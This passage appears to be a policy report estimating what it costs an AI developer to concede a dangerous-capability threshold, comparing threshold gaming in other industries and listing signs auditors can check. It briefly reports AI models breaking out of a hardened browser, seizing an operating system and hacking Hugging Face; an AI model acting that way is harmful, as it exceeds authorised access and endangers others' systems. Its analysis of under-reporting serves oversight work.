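The cost depends heavily on which generation of classifier the company runs. The table shows the first-year cost in billions of dollars, using the published figures for Anthropic's 2025 system and its later one.

| Item | With 2025 classifiers | With later classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier computing | 23.7% × 16 = 3.79 | 1% × 16 = 0.16 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38% × 40 = 0.15 | 0.05% × 40 = 0.02 |
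| Four-week delay | 4/52 × 10 = 0.77 | 4/52 × 10 = 0.77 |
| Extra security | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **5.01** | **1.25** |

Computing accounts for three quarters of the total with the older classifiers. The later ones cut the total by 75% and leave delay as the largest item, although the model and the threshold are the same.

The refusal figure for the older system is uncertain because Anthropic said the 0.38-point increase was not statistically significant in its sample. Using the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues later measured would cut the item from $0.15 billion to $0.03 billion, which hardly affects a total of $5 billion.

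The company may also lose customers to rivals that have not conceded a threshold. Anthropic warned prospective investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model after safety evaluations could affect its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If the invented company loses 2% of its revenue this way, the cost is another $0.8 billion, and the total with the later classifiers rises to $2.05 billion. To avoid double counting, this item covers all the customers who leave, the refusal item covers only the value of the blocked requests, and the delay item covers only the new model's missed sales.

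The developer may face a chance of losing one large customer rather than a steady 2% loss of revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each, according to Sacra. For a company with a similar customer base, a 2% expected loss could mean a 40% chance of losing one such customer and a 60% chance of losing none. Sacra also describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out, so some of the lost revenue might return with the next release.

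### From the first total to the attributable cost

The $2.05 billion includes money the company would have spent or lost whatever it found. Suppose its internal plans from before the finding show three things:

- It would have run a narrower classifier anyway, with half the computing and half the refusals.
- It would have spent $0.2 billion of the $0.3 billion on security, because the model is valuable and thieves would want it.
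- It would have launched a week late, because ordinary testing was behind schedule.

The estimate must also convert lost revenue into lost profit. The company spends 40 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, so each dollar of lost revenue reduces profit by about 60 cents, provided the company can use the idle computers for something else. Finally, suppose the company later recovers a quarter of the delayed sales from customers who waited for the model. The table is based on the later classifiers and again gives amounts in billions of dollars.

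| Item | First total | Less what would have happened anyway | As lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier computing | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delay | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Extra security | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Customers lost to rivals | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| **Total** | **2.05** | **1.57** | **0.93** |

The attributable cost is therefore about $0.93 billion, less than half the first total and a little over eight days' revenue. The same corrections reduce the estimate with the 2025 classifiers from $5.81 billion, which includes customers lost to rivals, to about $2.8 billion. A leading developer accepts losses of this order in ordinary commercial decisions. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

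Reactions from customers, investors and governments could raise or lower the net cost. New revenue of $1.54 billion, about 4% of the company's sales, would offset the cost entirely. A cybersecurity concession could conceivably bring in that much, but it is hard to imagine a biological one doing so.

### The inputs that change the result most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are judgments too, and a company with better records should use narrower ones.

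| Input | Low value | High value | Attributable cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier computing | 0.5% | 23.7% | 0.89 to 2.74 |
| Delay caused by the concession | None | 12 weeks | 0.67 to 1.70 |
| Revenue lost to rivals | None | 5% | 0.45 to 1.65 |
| Outside reaction | $0.5 billion gain | $0.5 billion loss | 0.43 to 1.43 |
| Security caused by the concession | None | $0.3 billion | 0.83 to 1.13 |
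| Wrongful refusals | None | 1% | 0.92 to 1.04 |

The estimate for classifier computing has the widest range, but it is also the easiest to settle because engineers can measure it in an afternoon. After that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the delay, how rivals respond and how outsiders react. All three are forecasts, so a manager can choose them to produce a high or low total. An auditor with limited time should spend most of it checking these forecasts.

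The cost of running classifiers also depends on the price of computing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and its filing says this costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that has to rent extra computing at short notice to run its classifiers will pay more than its average rate. If it can't rent any, it has to turn customers away. With 23.7% more computing per request, the hypothetical developer could serve only 81% of its traffic and would lose $7.7 billion in revenue. With 1% more, it would lose $0.4 billion. As with Astra, the same shortage makes the delay cheaper.

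Some developers may also lose revenue by removing customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same share of the hypothetical company's revenue would be $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion. If the concession led the company to enforce its rules against even a tenth of those customers, it would lose at least $0.2 billion, ten times the cost of wrongful refusals. However, many of the violations probably have nothing to do with weapons, and the company could have acted on them at any time.

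Some of these rows would not apply to a different threshold. Anthropic warned in its amended filing, as Rijo reported, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. That kind of threshold has little to do with what customers ask, so an estimate for it would include almost nothing for classifiers and refusals but would need a row for slower research.

### What a false finding would risk

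Suppose that managers know the model has reached the threshold and consider announcing that it has not. They would avoid the $0.93 billion, at the risk of a penalty if someone found out. On money alone, the two choices are equal when:

break-even probability of detection = attributable cost avoided ÷ loss if caught

Below that probability, the false finding is cheaper. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation makes almost no difference, because even if detection were certain, one fine would offset about 0.1% of the saving. The $10 million fine that lawmakers originally proposed would have offset about 1%.

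The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion for this company, which gives a break-even probability of 77%. But the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only when a developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and a company whose evidence was ambiguous could argue that it had not. That defence would be weaker if the company had withheld a test result, because the article also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information.

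Besides paying any fines, a company caught with a false finding still has to install the safeguards while customers are already using the model. Suppose this happens six months after launch. The company withdraws the model for four weeks and loses $0.46 billion in profit from sales it never recovers. Twice as many customers leave as after an honest concession, because the shutdown breaks products they built on the model, which costs another $0.96 billion. Rushed security work costs $0.2 billion, and running classifiers for half a year costs $0.04 billion. Before fines, conceding late therefore costs about $1.66 billion, compared with $0.93 billion for conceding on time.

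| Loss if caught | Total | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $0.001 billion | None; the false finding always pays |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 77% |
| $1 million fine and a late concession | $1.66 billion | 56% |
| 3% of turnover and a late concession | $2.86 billion | 32% |

In this example, the late concession gives the company more reason to be honest than either fine does. If the Commission could prove negligence in only half the cases it discovered, the last figure would rise from 32% to 41%. With the 2025 classifiers it would be 73%, because the company could save much more by not conceding.

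These probabilities refer to discovery while the model is still on the market. A developer that replaces its models every few months may expect to retire this one before anyone outside can build a case, and a fine years later would be less of a deterrent. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out private lawsuits, resignations and the loss of trust in the developer's later findings. It also assumes managers would lie for money. Most doubtful findings are probably less deliberate, and a manager who half-believes the model is safe will think detection much less likely.

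The largest loss may fall on people outside the company. Suppose a biological attack would cause $100 billion in harm. For the public, the safeguards cost about $0.45 billion, excluding profit that only moves to rivals, so they are worth having if they lower the chance of an attack in the first year by more than 0.45 percentage points.

The company would need a much larger reduction in risk to break even. If victims could recover only a tenth of the harm from it, because its assets are limited or the cause of the attack is hard to prove, the safeguards would have to lower the chance of an attack by more than 9 percentage points before they saved the company as much as they cost. Insurance may not make up the shortfall, given the limits on cover that Anthropic warned about in its prospectus. If the reduction is between 0.45 and 9 points, conceding benefits the public but loses the company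 money, so liability alone gives managers too little reason to do it.

### Common costing errors

Most errors in an estimate like this make the concession look more expensive than it is. The amounts below show how much each error would change the $0.93 billion estimate.

- Charging the concession for the whole safety programme, including the classifier, security work and testing that the company had already planned, adds $0.37 billion.
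- Treating lost revenue as lost profit adds $0.50 billion. This is probably the easiest mistake to make, because sales forecasts are usually in revenue.
- Treating postponed revenue as lost adds $0.09 billion here. It would add much more at a company that sells mainly through long contracts.
- Counting the same customers twice adds $0.24 billion if half of those who go to rivals leave because of the delay and their lost profit also appears under delay.
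- Using the 2025 classifier figures for a company that runs the later system adds about $1.9 billion, more than all the other errors in this list combined.
- Multiplying the first-year total by the number of years the model will be on sale repeats a delay that happens only once.

Other errors make a false finding look cheaper than it is. If a company compares the $0.93 billion only with a fine, it ignores the cost of conceding late, which is larger than the fine in this example. Comparing that figure with zero also assumes that no later test, incident or whistleblower will force the company to concede.

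## How firms in other industries behave just below regulatory thresholds

AI developers have made few capability findings and publish only part of the evidence behind them, so it is hard to tell from their record whether the cost of conceding a threshold influences what they find. Firms in other industries have faced regulatory thresholds for decades, and economists have studied thousands of these firms.

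A notch is a point at which a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in cost. For example, a French firm that grows from 49 employees to 50 has to set up a works council and share profits with its staff. Firms near a notch have a reason to stop just short of it, which creates a cluster that economists call bunching. A kink is milder because only the rate changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to each further euro of income. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research on both.

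### How to measure bunching

Counting the firms just below a threshold is not enough, because small firms outnumber large ones everywhere. Economists first estimate how many firms of each size would exist without the threshold. They often fit a smooth curve to the sizes further away, leaving out those close to the threshold because bunching distorts them. If the threshold is new, they can use earlier years instead. They then compare this expected number with the actual one:

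excess mass = sum of (observed firms − expected firms) over the sizes just below the threshold

missing mass = sum of (expected firms − observed firms) over the sizes just above it

Suppose the duties start at 50 employees. If firms have only moved from one side of that threshold to the other, the surplus of firms just below it should be about equal to the shortfall at or just above it.

| Employees | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
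|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 104 | 110 | +6 |
| 48 | 102 | 125 | +23 |
| 49 | 100 | 170 | +70 |
| 50 | 98 | 48 | −50 |
| 51 | 96 | 66 | −30 |
| 52 | 94 | 79 | −15 |
| 53 | 92 | 88 | −4 |

The excess mass and the missing mass are both 99 firms. Economists can compare thresholds in economies of different sizes by dividing the excess mass by the number of firms expected at the threshold. Here that is 99 ÷ 100, or about 1.

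The width of the gap also helps estimate what the duties cost. The gap closes after 53 employees, so a firm that would otherwise have had 53 is about the largest that finds it worthwhile to stay at 49. If each of the four employees it doesn't hire would have added €10,000 a year in profit, the firm gives up €40,000 a year to avoid the duties, so they must cost it about that much. This estimate holds only if the firm actually employs 49 people.

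A firm can also report a size just below a threshold without restraining its growth. It might falsely report 49 employees when it has 53. Or it might choose a favourable measurement, such as counting its staff after the seasonal workers have left, which can be legal. Restraint, false reporting and favourable measurement all produce the same spike in a chart of reported sizes, so economists need other evidence to tell them apart.

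### French firms with 49 employees

France is the best-known case. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 200,000 manufacturers a year. The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. In the French records, the line has a bulge starting at around 46 employees and a gap at 50, then resumes at a lower level, with fewer firms than expected at every larger size.

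The researchers paid most attention to that lower level. A one-off cost of reaching 50 employees would produce a bulge and a gap but would not shift the rest of the line down. They concluded that the duties act mainly like a tax on every worker, which they estimated at 2.3% of labour costs. In their main estimate, which assumes that wages cannot fall freely, the duties cost France 3.4% of GDP. With fully flexible wages, the estimate is 1.3%.

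Those records contain the number of employees each firm declared. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculates that number from social security records, which employers have to file for each worker, and finds no spike at 49.

Many firms misstate their size for no obvious reason. Even far from the threshold, only 10–20% declared the exact number the researchers calculated. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold, where a low number becomes useful. The share of firms leaving out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share leaving out exactly two jumped at 51, and so on, with each omission bringing the declared number to 49. The pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

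The researchers also checked whether errors in the social security data could have produced this result. If so, firms that declared one employee too many should have been unusually common at a true size of 48, but they weren't.

Firms may have had a reason to under-report the workforce they declared, even though the law bases the main duties on a different number, the full-time equivalent workforce. That number is complicated to calculate and nobody publishes it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, explain that the declared number is often the only one a trade union can look up when deciding where to ask for a works council. The declared number has no direct effect on a firm's taxes, so tax inspectors give it little attention, and a false one carries no tax penalty.

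Firms' compliance with the duties tracked their declared size. The share of firms with a works council, or an attempt to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but did not jump when true size passed 49. More than half of the firms with a true size of around 70 had not reported holding an election.

The two teams disagree about how much the duties cost. Garicano and colleagues knew that the spike was weaker in the social security data, but got similar estimates from it because their method relies mostly on the lower line above 50. Askenazy and colleagues found no break at 50 in their own reconstruction, and think the true cost may be much smaller than a model that assumes full compliance implies. Their evidence of false reporting is hard to dismiss because it compares two counts of the same firm. If a firm with 53 employees reports 49, it gives up no profit,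 and the €40,000 in the earlier example does not measure the cost of the duties.

### US companies that shrank their share value

American stock market rules provide better evidence of real restraint. Several depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied three thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*.

| Public float | Years studied | What a company could avoid by staying below |
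|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure of its finances, business, risks and governance |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | An outside auditor's review of its internal controls, and earlier deadlines for its reports |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Several disclosure and control rules, if it had recently gone public |

Companies bunched below all three thresholds. The researchers found no bunching in years when a threshold was not in force, and none at three other values that had no legal significance. A preference for round numbers, or some other quirk of the stock market, is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

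Companies just below a threshold had stayed there mainly by changing how they financed themselves. They replaced some of their equity with debt and paid out more to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, but did not significantly cut investment or change the rest of their operations.

Companies just below a threshold also seem to have timed bad news to reduce their measured float. The rules use the float at the end of the second quarter of a company's financial year, and these companies were more likely to release bad news in that quarter, though not in the next one. The news may have been entirely true, but releasing it then could lower the share price, and therefore the float, on the measurement date.

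Ewens and colleagues worked out how much extra debt a company had taken on when staying below the threshold was only just worthwhile, and used earlier research to estimate what that debt cost. From this, they estimated that the rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of debt, which is harder to observe than the bunching.

Asking companies directly may be a worse way to estimate compliance costs. When the regulator considered earlier filing deadlines, 46 companies with floats of about $75 million estimated that the change would cost them between $12,500 and $5 million, with a median of $125,000. Ewens and colleagues took the high figures as a sign that companies may greatly overstate such costs. An auditor should consider that a developer may likewise overstate the burden of a concession.

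A company may rearrange its finances to avoid a rule that would hardly affect its larger plans, so bunching also doesn't prove that a rule is ruinous. The researchers found that removing all the regulatory costs they had measured would reverse only 7.4% of the decline in private firms' likelihood of going public, even though politicians and business groups had blamed regulation for the fall in the number of listed companies.

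### Banks that measure their own risk

Regulators require banks to hold capital as a cushion against losses, and to hold more of it against riskier assets. Many banks can estimate the risk with their own models. Most of these rules have no threshold at which the requirement jumps, because each small reduction in estimated risk lowers the required capital slightly. Researchers therefore can't look for a cluster of estimates just below a threshold, but they can compare the estimates with how the assets later perform.

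*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual German loans. After a reform, banks could choose between their own models and a standard method. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, once they were comfortable with a model's reliability, according to a Cato Institute research brief. Because the approvals were staggered, the paper could compare portfolios that had already moved to the banks' own models with others that had not.

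Banks reported significantly less risk for the portfolios that had moved. In the working paper version, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models had predicted. If a bank predicts that 2% of its loans will default and 2.75% do, it has missed more than a quarter of the defaults. Banks that gained more from under-reporting also did more of it, which is strong evidence that the errors were not just random. Advance approval of the models did not prevent the under-reporting.

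*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied the assets that banks buy and sell on financial markets. A bank reports a level of loss that it expects to exceed only rarely. If that means one trading day in 100, its losses should exceed the level two or three times in a 250-day year. Ten such days would suggest that the bank had set the level too low.

When a bank's equity fell, it exceeded its own reported level substantially more often in the following quarter. Banks short of equity have the most reason to save capital. To test whether banks under-reported in order to save capital, Begley and colleagues used a point in the international rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and the results supported that explanation. In their first draft, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity tripled the number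 of such breaches. The summary of the published version gives no multiple, so this figure is best treated as rough.

Banks under-reported their risk especially often when the whole financial system was in danger. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concludes that the banks' figures are least informative when accurate ones are most needed.

A bank can get a low figure through its choice of modelling methods, without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' models, including the simulation method, the period over which losses are calculated and the amount of past data used. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. For example, a bank that uses only the last year of prices may leave out the most recent crisis. The bank could argue that older data are out of date, and a supervisor who looked only at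 that choice might agree.

### Pollution readings in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to submit an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

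To check the accuracy of the ordinary audits, independent engineers visited plants soon after the auditors and took the same measurements in the same places. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the air pollution limit for suspended particles, but only 41% of the engineers' readings met it. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers placed only 19% there, an excess of 54 percentage points if the engineers' readings are taken as the expected distribution.

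Some of the invented readings made clean plants look dirtier than they were. The engineers found more very low readings than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for the auditors to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to measure. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, less than proper sampling and testing would have cost. A result just below a limit can therefore be a sign that nobody measured carefully.

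The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
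- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Across all the pollutants, the ordinary audits falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the changes reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so their honesty evidently depended a good deal on who hired, paid and checked them.

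The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for suspended particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Because the first three changes were introduced together, the study could not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

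Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report was riskiest for those plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at roughly a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had never acted on them.

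### What carries over to AI

An AI developer near a capability threshold faces a sudden increase in burden, as French firms do at 50 employees. The increase can be far larger for the developer, up to a halt in development. The developer also has at least as much control over the measurement as a bank does.

All three responses are open to it.

| Response | In other industries | At an AI developer |
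|---|---|---|
| Real restraint | US companies replaced equity with debt | It leaves dangerous material out of the training data |
| False reporting | French firms declared 49 employees; auditors in Gujarat made up readings | It misstates a score or hides a test |
| Favourable measurement | Banks with little equity chose softer methods; US companies released bad news in the quarter that counted | It tests an early version, or gives the model too few attempts |

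The economy loses jobs and output when a productive French firm stops hiring at 49 employees, but a developer that actually keeps its model from learning how to make a weapon gives the public the protection the threshold was meant to provide. A model just below a threshold may therefore be a success, and an auditor needs to know how it ended up there.

The closest parallel is with French works councils. The headcount a firm declared determined whether it had to behave like a large firm, because the people who might have demanded a council could not see the true number of employees. Similarly, a developer's finding about whether its model has crossed a capability threshold largely determines which safeguards the American state laws enforce, and the outsiders who might object usually know only what the developer publishes.

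The German banks under-reported more when they had more to gain, so it is reasonable to expect more pressure on an AI developer's capability findings when the cost attributable to conceding a threshold is high. But the size of the effect at banks can't be used to estimate its size at AI developers, because the two industries' rules, penalties and supervisors are too different.

### Why a bunching test would fail

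A bunching test needs many cases, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and each releases a handful of major models a year. Even a few thousand listed companies is a small sample for this kind of research, which is partly why Ewens and colleagues used a special version of the method.

Suppose 20 AI models are scored on a common scale, and each has a 10% chance of falling in the band just below a threshold if developers don't manipulate the results. On average, two models would fall there. If manipulation doubled each model's chance to 20%, the average would rise to four. But honest developers would produce four or more about 13% of the time, so four would not be convincing evidence of manipulation. A researcher using the usual 5% cutoff would need to see at least five, which would happen only 37% of the time even with the manipulation. With 2,000 models, the same doubling would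 raise the expected number from 200 to 400, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

These figures overstate how well the test would perform, because they count each of the 20 models as an independent case. In practice, several would be successive versions from the same company, tested by the same staff.

AI capability thresholds also lack a common scale. Researchers can plot firms with 49 and 50 employees on a chart, but they can't plot "meaningful help to novices" in the same way. Even where developers rely on test scores, they use different tests and replace them as models improve, so scores from earlier years are a poor guide to what scores would have been without a threshold. A new model can also improve so much that it skips the range just below the threshold.

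AI developers can also move their own thresholds or change what those thresholds require, while French firms cannot on their own change the headcount at which their legal duties begin. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A developer that does this has no need to bunch its scores just below the threshold, so a smooth distribution of scores would not show that the burden of crossing it had no influence.

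The last difference is that customers pay for a more capable model, but they don't pay a French firm more for having 50 employees. Holding back a model's general ability would reduce a developer's sales, so the developer has a stronger reason than a French firm to look for a favourable measurement instead. Marketing also makes some under-reporting harder, because a company that advertises the best programming model in the world will struggle to persuade anyone that the model is poor at finding flaws in software. Customers will pay for hacking ability but rarely for help with biological weapons, so the pressure to find a model below the threshold is probably stronger in biology.

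Besides the spikes, the French and Indian researchers used a second measurement of the same firms or plants, from a source the firms did not control. They needed hundreds of cases or more to describe a whole industry, but a large enough gap between two measurements can raise doubts about a single report. An outsider can make the same comparison for one AI model by rerunning the developer's tests, though even if the scores matched, people could still disagree about whether the model had reached a threshold written in words.

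## Judging whether the cost has shaped a below-threshold finding

There are too few AI models for a bunching test, so an assessor has to judge findings one at a time. The suspicion that cost influences them rests on a short argument:

1. Conceding a capability threshold is costly.
2. The developer controls the finding.
3. The evidence leaves room for judgment.
4. Findings will therefore lean towards "below threshold".

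*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar argument about companies that compare their own estimates of their models' risk with a preset limit. The limit stops a company from deciding afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Because the estimates are uncertain and subjective, a company can get the result it wants and still look rigorous. The researchers preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds because they considered capability tests much less uncertain. In biology, the zone of ambiguity has since reduced that advantage.

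### How well the premises hold

Conceding a threshold costs a developer most the first time, when it has no safeguards to reuse. In November 2025, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company treated the model as High in biology and kept the safeguards it already used for GPT-5. It found the model below High in cybersecurity, a threshold it had never conceded. The cost of a first concession could explain why OpenAI treated the two areas differently, but so could an honest reading of the test results.

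Developers largely control their findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Anthropic promised a regular outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. These results describe published commitments, and a company may do more in private.

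A developer also decides who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Cybersecurity leaves less room for judgment than biology, because a working attack on well-defended software settles much of the argument about what a model can do. In expert-led tests before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Even so, under OpenAI's rule for its three hacking tests, a poor score can rule out High but no score can establish it, so the last step is always a judgment.

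Even if all three premises are true, they don't by themselves show that the cost shaped the finding. The cost would also have to influence the people who make the finding, and they may have stronger reasons to resist it, such as fear of exposure or a belief that the model is dangerous. Outsiders can rarely observe how these people respond, but one insider has described it.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

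Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, when the company published the version he had led, he wrote that staff knew that declaring a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could badly damage the company and would do the public little visible good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

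Karnofsky had several reasons to expect the pressure to grow. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without nearly pausing development, possibly for years, and he expected a pause to look like a false alarm.

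Protecting models against jailbreaks for ASL-3 was ambitious but achievable, so staff could respond to an approaching threshold by building the safeguards. When a company can't build the safeguards but wants to avoid a pause, it has to find that its model is below the threshold, accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, or change its policy.

An auditor who examines only the capability finding could miss pressure on the judgment about whether safeguards are adequate. Karnofsky recalled that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it included stopping sophisticated insiders, whom the May 2025 footnote excluded. He thought Anthropic probably met the less demanding interpretation even without its limits on outbound data.

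Karnofsky was defending a controversial rewrite, and his account of harmful pressure helps his case. But the admission also gives people reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier findings, which makes it more believable. GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the new policy, so he was not alone in seeing it.

His assurance about the calls themselves is weaker evidence. People are poor judges of how pressure has affected them, and "not unreasonable" is a low standard when the evidence supports either answer, because a company could choose "below" every time and still meet it.

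### Signs to check

An assessor can look for five signs that cost has shaped a finding. Each has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | What to ask for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt counts in favour of "below" | The rule for unclear cases, and any written dissent | The threshold describes an extreme capability that few models could have |
| Testers made little effort to draw out the model's full ability | Attempts, tools and time allowed, compared with the tests used in marketing | The tools were new, or outside testers had little time |
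| The threshold changes as models approach it | Every version of the wording, with the latest test results at each date | The old wording measured the wrong thing |
| A harder test replaces one the model has passed | The score on the old test, and the pass mark set for it | A test that every model passes tells nobody anything |
| The finding appears on launch day | Dated drafts, and the date each safeguard was ready | The final version of a model exists only shortly before launch |

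The cybersecurity finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how hard these signs can be to read. The model's main advance was "compaction", which lets it continue a long task after filling its working memory. OpenAI used compaction in its own tests and said a main reason the model had improved at hacking was that it could handle long tasks better. Irregular, an outside security company, had the tools for compaction but little time to experiment with them. It found the model about as capable as the older GPT-5 or slightly worse. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

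Irregular's result supported the below-threshold finding but may have understated the model's capabilities. METR, which tested the model for other dangers, also tried compaction and saw no significant benefit, so any understatement could be small.

OpenAI had also been changing its hacking tests since April 2025. For this release, it added four scenarios to its simulated-network test. The model passed every older scenario for which OpenAI gave a result, but it passed only two of the new ones, partly passed another and failed the last. The below-threshold finding didn't depend on the new scenarios, though, because the model also fell short of the marks OpenAI set for hacking puzzles and for attacks on web applications.

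The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not meet the criteria for High. It also asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards and better use of the model's abilities in outside testing. OpenAI published this on launch day and predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold. Less than three months later it conceded the threshold for GPT-5.3-Codex.

By then the model had improved and OpenAI had had more time to build safeguards. The company may have waited to concede the threshold until the safeguards were ready, or the model and the safeguards may have happened to advance together. Dated drafts could show which. If staff argued for High in November and lost because the safeguards weren't finished, that would be strong evidence that cost shaped the finding, but no such evidence is public.

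### The research threshold that Anthropic redefined

Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for automating AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, for a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. According to GovAI, Anthropic had already measured the higher threshold this way.

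Anthropic therefore kept the higher threshold and dropped the lower one. A model that could replace a junior researcher but not double the pace of progress no longer crosses any threshold. The lower threshold had also required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, which put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" at the new threshold, though its regular risk reports may include some of the same analysis.

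This is a clear example of a threshold changing as models approach it. Karnofsky acknowledged that it might fairly soon be too late to make a change. But he had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared, so a single awkward test result probably didn't prompt it.

Anthropic also explained its rewrite, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with changes that came without a clear justification. In February 2025, for instance, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI said in its framework only that it might give the outsiders unredacted documents.

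The rewrite also made the higher threshold much less burdensome to concede, and Anthropic later warned investors that it might be about to meet that threshold. This suggests that the rewrite was not meant to create a threshold Anthropic would never have to concede.

Cost clearly influenced the policy, as Anthropic said. Whether the policy spared the company a concession depends on how close its models were to the lower threshold in February 2026. An auditor could settle that by asking for the last internal assessment against the old wording, and could also have the current model judged against that wording.

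### Did OpenAI's internal prototype reach Critical?

Anthropic's case concerns a rewritten threshold, while the dispute at OpenAI is about a model that the company may never have made a finding on. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable internal prototype, for which it gave no rating.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

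- **Exploits:** without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- **Attacks:** given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets.

Several specialists thought the prototype qualified as Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" a model that met the criteria, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the criteria supported that view. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the prototype didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Johnston also said OpenAI could argue that "all severity levels" requires a more serious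 exploit than the models had used, such as one that takes over the core of an operating system.

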